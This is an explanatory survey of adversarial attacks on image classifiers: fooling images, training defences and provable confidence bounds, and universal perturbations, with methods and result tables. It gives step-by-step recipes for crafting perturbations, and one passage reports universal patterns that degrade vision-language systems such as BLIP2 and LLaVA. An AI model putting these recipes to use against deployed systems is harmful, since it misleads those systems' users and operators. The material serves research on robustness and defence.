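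The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, including those that use max or average pooling. It doesn't cover vision transformers such as ViT-B/16, whose attention layers are not affine on polytopes. But in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, scattered pixels fooled ViT-B/16 more easily than they fooled the two convolutional networks, so networks' confidence about fooling images can't depend on ReLUs alone.

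### Real images are bounded

As an image's pixel values are multiplied by a growing factor α, the image moves along a ray that leaves the cube of possible images once its brightest value exceeds 1, perhaps long before the ray enters its last polytope. The theorem gives no limit on how large α has to be, so by itself it doesn't prove that any fooling images exist within the cube. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and measured what happens both inside and outside the cube.

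The researchers generated images of random static and found the smallest factor by which they could multiply the pixel values to get 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images, setting every value above 1 back to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. In a separate test, they measured average confidence on smoothed noise before and after a gradient search that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. All the networks in the table had ordinary training.

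| Training data | Confidence on test images | On smoothed noise | On noise after a search | Median factor α for static | Clipped static above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images are valid, and nearly all of them fool the networks. But clipping moves an image off its ray, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. At a factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 becomes 1, which is about 88% of the values in uniform static. The CIFAR-10 result therefore mostly concerns nearly white pictures with coloured specks. The MNIST result is more informative, because a factor of 1.5 clips only a third of the values and the images still look like ordinary static.

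On the smoothed noise, all four networks were less confident than on test images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), across eight datasets and with both convolutional networks and transformers. They tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of ImageNet objects. To measure the difference, they trained a small model to tell the new inputs from the old ones. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant answer, which was roughly the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that is a confidence of about 0.1 in each.

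Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers. Training images produce values there that lie mostly in a few directions, and the weights respond mainly to those directions. Unfamiliar images produce values that align less with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants determine most of the output. That output is close to the best answer one could give without seeing the image.

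This is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the two results concern different ways of being far from the data. Kang and colleagues looked at changes in what an image contains, and their mathematical analysis limits the input to a Euclidean norm of at most 1. The theorem keeps the pattern fixed and multiplies it by ever larger factors, so even a weak signal eventually dominates.

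Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs. A search for fooling images is a search for such exceptions, because it keeps only the changes that increase the network's response. The gradient searches by Hein and colleagues raised the average confidence on MNIST noise from 0.463 to 1.000 by changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The sparse images of Kumano and colleagues resembled photographs in a network's second-to-last layer, which suggests that the signal need not fade before it reaches that layer.

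## Can a network be trained to reject meaningless images?

One possible remedy for fooling images is to add meaningless images to the training data and teach the network to reject them. An easy test is to try new images of the same kind, such as fresh samples of noise. A harder test is to search again, as an attacker would, for images that the retrained network still classifies with high confidence. Networks often reject every fresh sample of noise but fail the harder test.

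### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues took CPPN images that had fooled a network, put them in an extra class and trained a second network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved new images against the second network, added these to the extra class, trained a third network, and so on.

On MNIST, they continued until they had 15 networks, including the original. The second network's training data contained 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there were images of each digit, and each later network had 1,000 more than the one before. The retraining gave no lasting protection. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell to 72.5% on the fourth network and 76.1% on the seventh, but each time it rose above 97% on the next network. On the fifteenth it was 99.2%, although fooling images now made up about a quarter of the training data. Every network still misclassified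 only about 1% of ordinary digits, so the extra class did no harm there.

The result was different on ImageNet, where Nguyen and colleagues trained a new AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images in the extra class, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class. The median confidence of newly evolved CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining without this imbalance in class size did not prevent fooling. On MNIST, adding extra fooling images made no difference.

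Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from MNIST digits. To see what the new AlexNet had learned, they showed it 70 CPPN images that visitors to Picbreeder had bred. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had learned features common to CPPN images, which helps to explain why evolving new fooling images had become harder. But all 70 show things that people can identify, so the network had learned to reject a style of drawing rather than a lack of meaning. The 11.7% figure also comes only from CPPN images, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to static.

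Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on ordinary images. Moving a noise sample one step with the fast gradient sign method could still fool the network.

Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues with perturbed digits suggest why training on random noise gives a network little protection against attack. Random noise has no preferred direction, so it rarely changes an image the way an attacker would. A maxout network trained with a random shift of fixed size at each pixel misclassified 86.2% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training. A larger network trained on digits altered by that method misclassified 17.9%.

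### Retraining newer networks

Gupta and colleagues repeated the extra-class experiment on three ImageNet networks, using 10,000 fooling images for training. They adjusted only the final layer of each network.

| Network | Attack | Median confidence before | Median confidence after | Classes fooled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.8% | 84.0% | 90.9% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
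| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.9% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.6% | 60.1% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 79.5% | 2.6% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.5% | 75.4% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 99.5% | 99.95% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.6% | 99.99% | 100% |

The two evolutionary attacks each had the same budget before and after retraining, 2,000 queries per class for CPPN images and 50,000 for the direct encoding. SPOOF had 50,000 queries before and 150,000 after, because its confidence was still rising at the original limit. Its slightly higher medians after retraining therefore show that three times as many queries were enough to overcome retraining, not that retraining had no effect.

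Retraining made a large difference only for the direct encoding on ResNet-50, and even there the target label ranked first for about a third of the classes. SPOOF also sets pixels one at a time, and it reached 99.7% on the retrained ResNet-50, so the network's resistance to full-image static did not extend to scattered pixels on a black background.

The AlexNet results for CPPN images differ greatly from those of Nguyen and colleagues, who saw the median fall to 11.7% with the same attack, the same number of queries and a similar number of fooling images. The most likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network. Retraining only the final layer can reweight the features that the network already computes but can't create new ones. The results of Gupta and colleagues are therefore good evidence against retraining the final layer alone, but weaker evidence against retraining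 in general.

### Training on the most confident noise

Hein and colleagues designed two training methods that need no extra class. Both train the network to spread its confidence evenly over the existing classes when the input is noise.

The simpler method, CEDA, fills half of every training batch with noise and penalises the network for its confidence in the class it rates most likely for each noise image. Half of these images start as static and half as training images with their pixels shuffled. Blurring then gives them some larger-scale structure, and rescaling restores their contrast.

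The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), adds a search:

1. Generate a noise image z.
2. Follow the gradient for 40 steps to find an image u with the highest possible confidence in any class, without moving any pixel value more than 0.3 from its value in z.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the top confidence at u, while also raising the confidence in the correct labels of ordinary training images.

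The quantity that training minimises is

average of −log p(correct label) + λ × average of max log p_top(u)

The first average is over ordinary training images and the second is over noise images. The maximum is over all u within 0.3 of z, where p_top(u) is the network's highest confidence in any class at u. λ sets the weight of the second term. Without the search, u is z and the formula describes CEDA. ACET is in effect adversarial training around noise instead of photographs.

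Hein and colleagues tested the trained networks on new noise and then ran a stronger search of 200 steps within the same limit of 0.3. The table gives the average top confidence. For networks with ordinary training, the search raised this average to 1.000 on all four datasets.

| Training data | Lowest possible | CEDA, new noise | CEDA, after search | ACET, new noise | ACET, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
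| MNIST | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.162 |
| SVHN | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.946 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.985 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.985 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

CEDA's results on new noise are perfect, but on three of the four datasets a search near that noise finds images that the network classifies with almost 100% confidence. ACET prevents this with little effect on the error rate for ordinary images, which went from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST.

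ACET's effect is specific to noise. A CIFAR-10 network shown CIFAR-100 photographs, whose classes it had never learned, had an average confidence of 0.764 with or without ACET. The method also does not remove the growth in confidence that the theorem about ReLU networks predicts. In a test with brightened and clipped static, ACET reduced the share of images above 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on SVHN.

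### Searching outside the training limits

ACET's training search and the test search both cover images within 0.3 of a noise image in the max norm. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) trained ACET networks around static with the usual limit, then searched a region of a different shape. This was an ellipsoid around static that allows large changes in the directions in which the training images vary most and small changes in the others. A search succeeded if it found an image on which the network's confidence was higher than its median confidence on ordinary test images.

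No search succeeded on MNIST, but 64.5% of searches did on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on SVHN and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein explain that the ellipsoids are large and overlap little with the regions that the training covered. Surprisingly, the success rates fell to between 0% and 3.5% when they trained ACET around photographs from a large web collection instead of static, even though the attack still started from static.

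Failing to find a fooling image is also only weak evidence that a network is safe. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that an unfamiliar image may switch off every unit in some layer. The gradient is then zero, so the search has no direction to follow, even if there are confidently classified images nearby. Some methods looked much more robust than they were until Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried images made to fool other networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, later broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks.

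### Proving that confidence stays low

A proof covers every image in a region, including those a search would miss. Bitterwolf and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit in a network can take.

Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.01. The value of a unit that computes twice the first minus the second then lies between 2 × 0.49 − 0.41 = 0.57 and 2 × 0.51 − 0.39 = 0.63. These limits become the input ranges for the next layer, and repeating the calculation through to the output gives an upper limit on each class's lead over every other class. With ten classes, if no class can lead another by more than d, no confidence can exceed 1/(1 + 9e^(−d)). For d = 0.97, the limit is about 22.7%.

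Bitterwolf and colleagues proved the same limit for a photograph of a chimpanzee shown to a CIFAR-10 network, which has no class for chimpanzees. The limit holds for every image within 0.01 of the photograph in the max norm. Their training method, GOOD, lowers such limits directly, using 50 million small web photographs as examples of what to reject.

They measured the results with the AUC, the probability that a network is more confident about a random ordinary test image than about a random image from outside its task. Guessing gives 50%. To calculate the guaranteed AUC, they replaced the network's confidence on each outside image with the proven upper limit on that confidence. When the outside images were static, networks with full GOOD training had a guaranteed AUC of 100% on MNIST, 99.8% on SVHN and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network still classified 90.1% of ordinary test images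 correctly, the same share as a network of the same design with ordinary training.

Photographs of unfamiliar things were much harder to reject. The CIFAR-10 network's guaranteed AUC was only 54.2% against CIFAR-100 photographs. Even without perturbation, its AUC was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% after ordinary training. The web collection included pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, so the training also lowered the network's confidence in images it was supposed to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced this problem by seeking the guarantee for only the easiest 80% of the outside images.

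The strong results on static also have limited relevance to fooling images. Almost every point in the cube is static, so a network with low confidence on static has low confidence across most of pixel space by volume. But someone making a fooling image can search anywhere in the cube and needs only one exception. A proof about images within 0.01 of a static image does not cover a black image with a few hundred coloured pixels.

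The method also works only for fairly shallow networks, because the limits become too loose in deep ones. Meinke and colleagues get around this with ProoD, which adds a small second network to an ordinary classifier. The second network estimates q, the probability that an image belongs to the task at all. The final probability of a class is

p(class) = q × p(class, according to the classifier) + (1 − q)/K

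where K is the number of classes. The classifier's own probability can't exceed 1, so the final confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes and a proof that q stays below 0.05, the limit is 0.145, however confident the classifier is. Only the small network needs a proof, so the classifier can have any design.

ProoD also stops confidence from growing without limit far from the data. The weights in the small network's last layer are all negative, and its ReLU units never output less than zero, so larger outputs can only lower q.

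*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that certified methods, including GOOD and ProoD, can't yet compete with adversarially trained methods, which lack guarantees, when perturbations can be as large as 8/255. This common limit is about three times the 0.01 that GOOD used for CIFAR-10.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

An ordinary extra class can fail far from the training data because its score grows at the same kind of rate as the others, so any class may have the highest score there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* proposes PreLoad, a method that makes the extra class's score grow faster. The ordinary scores are weighted sums of the values in the network's second-to-last layer. The extra class's score is a weighted sum of the squares of those values, with only positive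 weights.

Suppose that layer has a single value g, an ordinary class scores 2g, and the extra class scores 0.1g² − 3.

| g | Ordinary class | Extra class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 37 |
| 50 | 100 | 247 |

The ordinary class wins while g is small, as it should for familiar images, but the extra class overtakes it at about g = 21. The paper proves that no ordinary class's confidence can approach 1 as an image's pixel values are scaled up indefinitely. For ReLU networks, it also proves that the extra class eventually wins in almost every direction.

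The experiments measured how many outside images a network accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. On static multiplied by 10,000, networks with ordinary training accepted at least 99.4% of the images on all five datasets, and PreLoad accepted none. Networks with an ordinary extra class accepted 20% on average on CIFAR-10. The spread of the results suggests that the network accepted every image in one of five training runs and none in the other four.

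But static multiplied by 10,000 is not a valid image, and the theorem doesn't establish how far from the data the extra class takes over. In the CIFAR-10 tests, PreLoad accepted 6.0% of valid images that included noise and photographs from other datasets, compared with 5.7% for a network with an ordinary extra class and 51.1% for one with no extra class. Squaring the values therefore made no clear difference inside the cube. The tests used fixed sets of images, so they don't show how well PreLoad would resist a search for fooling images.

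### Modelling the images themselves

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that a generative model might recognise a fooling image by its low probability. But when Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model called the MP-DBM, it misclassified nearly all slightly altered digits. They chose this model, a kind of Boltzmann machine, because it allows the gradient calculations that an attack needs and classifies digits well without a separate discriminative classifier. The errors therefore had to come from the generative model itself. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant, but left open whether another form of generative training might work. In experiments by Golan and colleagues, a generative digit classifier did best, which suggests that some forms do help, at least on MNIST.

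More powerful generative models can give high probability to images unlike their training data, so Meinke and Hein chose a much simpler model whose behaviour far from the data they could control. Their method, CCU, combines probabilities with the same formula as ProoD but calculates q from two mixtures of bell curves, the first describing the training images and the second a broad collection of photographs. The second mixture's bell curves are wider, so its total exceeds the first's by an ever larger factor as images get far from the data. When the second total is 99 times the first, q is 0.01, and with ten classes no confidence can exceed 0.109.

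For each of 200 samples of static, Meinke and Hein calculated the largest ellipsoid in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 11% (1.1% for CIFAR-100). None of these ellipsoids contained a training or test image. The researchers then searched them for images that would fool other networks. One of these networks had learned from the broad collection to give low confidence to unfamiliar photographs. On CIFAR-10, it distinguished plain static from real test images with an AUC of 98.8%. But in every ellipsoid, on all five datasets tested, the search found an image that fooled it.

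The bell curves are too crude to help near real photographs. When Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with CCU, changing each pixel value in CIFAR-100 photographs by at most 0.01 reduced the network's AUC from 93.0% to 23.3%. A related method, DDU, fits bell curves to the values inside a trained network instead of to the pixels. In the PreLoad experiments, DDU rejected all the static multiplied by 10,000, but on CIFAR-10 it accepted 38.0% of the valid images, more than six times as many as an ordinary extra class did.

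## How can a single perturbation fool a network on most images?

A universal perturbation adds the same faint pattern to every photograph, whereas a fooling image replaces the photograph altogether. Researchers first made these patterns from thousands of photographs, and later from a network's weights alone or even without the network.

### Adding up small pushes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the pattern v gradually while going through a set of training photographs:

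1. Start with a pattern in which every value is zero.
2. Take the next photograph x and run x + v through the network. If the label already differs from the label of x, move on to the next photograph.
3. Otherwise, find the extra change r with the smallest Euclidean norm that makes the network give x + v + r a different label from x.
4. Add r to v.
5. If v now exceeds the norm limit, replace it with the nearest pattern that doesn't.
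6. Continue through the set, as many times as necessary, until v fools a chosen share of the photographs.

For step 3, the researchers used DeepFool, an approximate method that treats the class boundaries near the image as flat, moves the image towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.

Step 5 depends on the norm. With a max-norm limit of 10, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, it resets every value above 10 to 10 and every value below −10 to −10. With a Euclidean limit of 2,000, it shrinks the whole pattern evenly, so a pattern with a norm of 2,500 keeps 80% of its strength. A push that fools the network on one photograph can undo the effect on an earlier one, so a single pass through the photographs may not be enough.

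The team used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, and measured the fooling rate on 50,000 others. VGG-F is a small convolutional network, and the numbers in the other networks' names are their layer counts.

| Network | Euclidean limit of 2,000 | Max-norm limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
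| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

A random pattern with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only about 10% of photographs. The universal patterns worked almost as well on new photographs as on the 10,000 used to compute them, with fooling rates differing by at most 2.4 percentage points. Each network has many such patterns. Processing the photographs in a different order produced a different pattern for GoogLeNet each time, and the cosine similarity between any two of five patterns was at most 0.1.

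The algorithm doesn't find the strongest pattern within the limit. Instead of searching for the smallest pushes, most later methods use the gradient to raise the network's average error over a batch of photographs. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the network harder to fool before each update to the pattern. They slightly adjust copies of the network's weights and of the photographs so that the network becomes more confident in its original labels. With the same max-norm limit and number of photographs, their patterns fooled the original networks on 92.9% (ResNet-152) to 98.4% (VGG-16) of images.

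Zhang and colleagues' method also needs far fewer photographs. With 500, fewer than one per class, it fooled GoogLeNet on 88.1% of images and VGG-16 on 96.8%. With the same number, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2016 algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on just over 30%. However, when Zhang and colleagues ran the 2016 algorithm themselves with 10,000 photographs, it fooled GoogLeNet on 55.0% of images, compared with the 78.9% originally reported, so its success seems to depend on details of the set-up.

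### Where the fooled images go

To see which labels fooled images receive, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each ImageNet class to the label that GoogLeNet most often gave to that class's fooled images. The arrows formed several separate groups, and in each group most of them pointed to a single label, even though the algorithm doesn't target particular labels. The researchers suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of pixel space, which would make them easy to reach from most photographs.

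### From one network to another

An attacker often has no access to the target network and has to make the pattern on a substitute. The table gives fooling rates for the 2016 patterns with the max-norm limit of 10. Each column is a pattern, named after the network used to make it, and each row is a network it was tested on.

| Network attacked | VGG-16 pattern | VGG-19 pattern | GoogLeNet pattern | ResNet-152 pattern | CaffeNet pattern | VGG-F pattern |
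|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| VGG-19 | 73.1% | 77.8% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.5% | 53.6% | 78.9% | 50.5% | 47.7% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| CaffeNet | 55.8% | 57.2% | 43.8% | 46.3% | 93.3% | 71.8% |
| VGG-F | 63.4% | 64.0% | 46.2% | 46.3% | 74.0% | 93.7% |

Even the worst combination, a GoogLeNet pattern applied to VGG-16, changes 39.2% of labels. Patterns transfer best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The patterns from these two networks are also the best choices against an unknown network, since each fools every other network in the table on more than half of the photographs.

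### Patterns made without photographs

These patterns might owe their power to the photographs behind them. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, removed the photographs from the search. They start with random values between −10 and 10 and feed this pattern to the network by itself, as if it were an image. Gradient steps then change the pattern to minimise

loss = −log( a₁ × a₂ × … × a_K )

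where a₁ to a_K are the average outputs of the units in each of K convolutional layers. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so doubling the average output of a weakly active layer counts as much as doubling that of a strongly active one. The search therefore has to excite all the layers. Most values soon reach the limit of 10, so every 300 steps the method halves the pattern to give it room to change. The hope is that the pattern will set off so many irrelevant responses that the photograph's own features no longer decide the label.

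Gradient ascent also produces fooling images. This search differs only in that it increases activity throughout the network instead of confidence in one class, and keeps the pattern faint. Although the pattern isn't made from a natural image, it changed the label of 81.6% of photographs on VGG-F, 80.9% on CaffeNet, 56.4% on GoogLeNet, 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19. Mopuri and Garg did use 1,000 held-out photographs to decide which version of the pattern to keep.

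A pattern made without photographs can fool a network more often than one made from photographs outside the network's training dataset. When the 2016 algorithm used pictures from Places-205, a dataset of scenes, to attack a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, it fooled the network on only 28.2% of images, half the rate of the pattern made without photographs.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much information about photographs helps to craft a universal perturbation. They fed the network the perturbation alone, then added it to random noise with the same average brightness and range as photographs, and then to real training photographs. In all three cases they optimized the perturbation only to increase the network's activity.

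| Network | Random pattern | Pattern alone | Pattern on noise | Pattern on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% |

Photographs add little to the fooling rate on the two small networks but more than double it on ResNet-152. Part of that gap comes from the method. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* lists a later method that reached 65.4% on ResNet-152 using artificial jigsaw images instead of photographs. The same method reached between 86.8% and 91.1% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the two larger VGG networks.

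### The directions a layer amplifies most

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a perturbation that disrupts a single layer. A small perturbation ε changes the layer's output by approximately Jε, where J is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output value changes with each pixel value. The most disruptive perturbation is the one within the norm limit that makes the total size of Jε over a batch of photographs as large as possible. Mathematicians call such a direction a singular vector.

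For 64 photographs and one early layer of VGG-19, the full table J would take up about 30 terabytes. The researchers avoid storing it by using the power method, which starts with any pattern, multiplies it by J and then by J with its rows and columns swapped, rescales the result and repeats. Each round shifts the pattern towards the directions that J amplifies most. Software can calculate these products without storing J.

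The best patterns computed from 64 photographs, with a max-norm limit of 10, fooled VGG-16 on 52% of images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. A pattern computed from 16 photographs still fooled VGG-19 on 56% of images. Layers near the input generally gave better patterns than layers near the output. The best VGG-19 pattern, which looked like a dense web of edges, fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the patterns computed for those networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all these networks begin by detecting edges, so false edges disrupt them all.

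Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute a perturbation for each class without using photographs or search. They delete the ReLUs from a copy of the network and replace max pooling with averaging. The copy is then affine, so a single table of weights, with one row per class, describes how its scores depend on the pixels. To attack a class, they subtract its row from the average of the other rows, then shift each pixel value up or down by 10 according to the sign of the matching entry in the result.

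This fooled VGG-F on 51.7% of images, VGG-16 on 46.0% and ResNet-50 on 33.8%. The calculation takes seconds, but it produces a separate pattern for every class, and the attacker has to know what each photograph shows. The fooling rate also varies greatly between classes: on VGG-16, it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

### Textures from computer graphics

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) noticed that universal perturbations resemble procedural noise, the textures that graphics software generates to imitate natural surfaces. They generated such textures without using any network and tried them as perturbations.

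Perlin noise starts with a grid laid over the picture and a random direction at each grid point. Each grid point defines a slope in its direction, and the value at a pixel is a smooth blend of the slopes from the four surrounding points. Adding versions with finer grids gives more detail. Co and colleagues then pass the values through a sine wave, which turns the smooth variation into narrow bands, like contour lines on a map. Four numbers control the texture: the horizontal and vertical grid spacing, the number of grids and the frequency of the sine wave. Their other texture, Gabor noise, consists of many copies of a small striped patch scattered at random.

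They generated 1,000 random textures of each kind and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The results count every wrong label, including those the network gives without a perturbation, so they are not fooling rates. The max-norm limit was also higher, at 16. Inception v3, a convolutional network, mislabelled 22.3% of the unaltered photographs and 27.0% with ordinary random noise. It mislabelled 49.1% with the median Gabor texture and 57.7% with the median Perlin texture. The table shows the effect of one strong Perlin texture on five networks.

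| Network | Errors without the texture | Errors with the texture |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

An attacker who can submit images to the network can also tune the four numbers. Co and colleagues used 50 photographs to find a texture that made Inception v3 err on 71.4% of the 5,000 test photographs.

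Perlin textures often produced the labels "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain", which suit their banded look. But for about 80% of these textures, no label covered more than 10% of the images. A pattern can therefore fool a network on most photographs without making it assign them the same few labels.

People may well notice a change of 16. Co and colleagues point out that coarse patterns are easier to see than fine ones with the same norm. However, in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which uses CLIP to make universal patterns, nearly all of ten volunteers rated images with changes of this size as normal. The volunteers were specialists in adversarial robustness, and the result applies to only one kind of pattern.

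### Transformers and CLIP

Universal patterns also transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns using vision transformers and added them to photographs given to five convolutional networks. A pattern from ViT-B fooled the five networks on an average of 54.6% of images, and fooled ResNet-152 on 38.3%. A pattern from DeiT-B, another transformer, averaged 39.5%.

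It is less clear whether transformers themselves are harder to fool. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that they are more robust were often based on comparisons between large transformers trained on huge datasets and smaller convolutional networks. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared the two designs under the same training method, using both universal and individually tailored perturbations. The transformer was less robust than a ResNet-50 when both were trained with MoCoV3, but more robust when both were trained with DINO. Both methods train networks without labels. Universal perturbations removed 38% of ResNet-50's accuracy after MoCoV3 training and 50% after ordinary training with labels.

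CLIP has no fixed classes, so an attack on it needs a different goal. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for a pattern that, when added to a photograph, changes CLIP's vector for it as much as possible. They average this change over many photographs and several versions of CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns images into vectors. Their largest run chooses 16 of 64 encoders at each step, favouring those that the current pattern fools least. They limit the pattern's max-norm to 12/255.

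On nine encoders outside the 64, the finished pattern removed 63.4% of the original accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 75.6% over eight datasets. On CIFAR-10 it removed 87.6%, which would take an encoder from 90% accuracy to about 11%, close to guessing. A pattern made on a single encoder removed 48.4% on average. One made for ordinary classifiers with the method of Mopuri and colleagues removed 40.7%, even though CLIP learns from captions rather than ImageNet labels.

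The same pattern also affected systems that describe pictures. On one set of photographs, it lowered the caption score of BLIP2 by 64.1% and that of LLaVA-7B by 29.6%. On one set of questions about pictures, its effect on answers ranged from 67.3% for BLIP2 to 4.0% for MiniGPT-4.

Many of the patterns made using CLIP look to people like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, but CLIP's encoders match them to unrelated concepts such as cheese. Patterns made using encoders trained on satellite and aerial images look like those images, so Huang and colleagues attribute the visible structure to the training data.

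### Retraining against universal patterns

The simplest defence is to train on photographs with universal patterns added. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made ten patterns for VGG-F and continued its training for five passes through the data, adding one of the ten to about half of the photographs. A new pattern made for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

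According to the survey, the problem is that the set of patterns is fixed, so the network learns to withstand those patterns and few others. Making a new pattern for every training step would avoid this, but one such method takes about 20 times as much computation as normal training. Universal adversarial training, which takes less computation, keeps a single pattern and updates it alongside the network's weights. A later version keeps one pattern per class, which makes the network considerably more robust.

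Ordinary adversarial training, with perturbations tailored to individual images, also gives some protection. In the tests with Perlin noise, the texture raised Inception-ResNet v2's error rate by 38 percentage points without this training and by 26 with it. The adversarially trained network was most vulnerable to coarser textures, and Co and colleagues suspect that it had been trained mostly on fine-grained ones. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in adversarially trained CLIP encoders, which remained vulnerable to universal patterns limited in Euclidean norm and to patches covering part of the image.

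On MNIST, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues looked for directions shared by many perturbations tailored to individual images. Random mixtures of the five most important directions fooled an ordinary network on 36% of digits, but an adversarially trained one on only 1.7%. A search for the best single pattern could fool more digits than a random mixture, so 1.7% is not an upper limit.

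## Why do universal perturbations exist?

A universal perturbation has to push most photographs across a class boundary, whereas a perturbation made for one photograph only has to push that photograph across the nearest one. The boundaries near most photographs must therefore have something in common. One explanation is geometric and concerns the directions in which the boundaries face and bend. The other is that networks rely on patterns people don't notice, and a universal perturbation contains one strong enough to outweigh the photograph.

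### Boundaries that face the same way

The shortest perturbation that changes a photograph's label meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction, the normal, shows which way the boundary faces at that point. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that if the normals near different photographs were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as the random noise needed to fool the network. They estimated that this noise has a Euclidean norm of about 20,000 for a typical ImageNet photograph, whereas their universal perturbations had a norm of 2,000.

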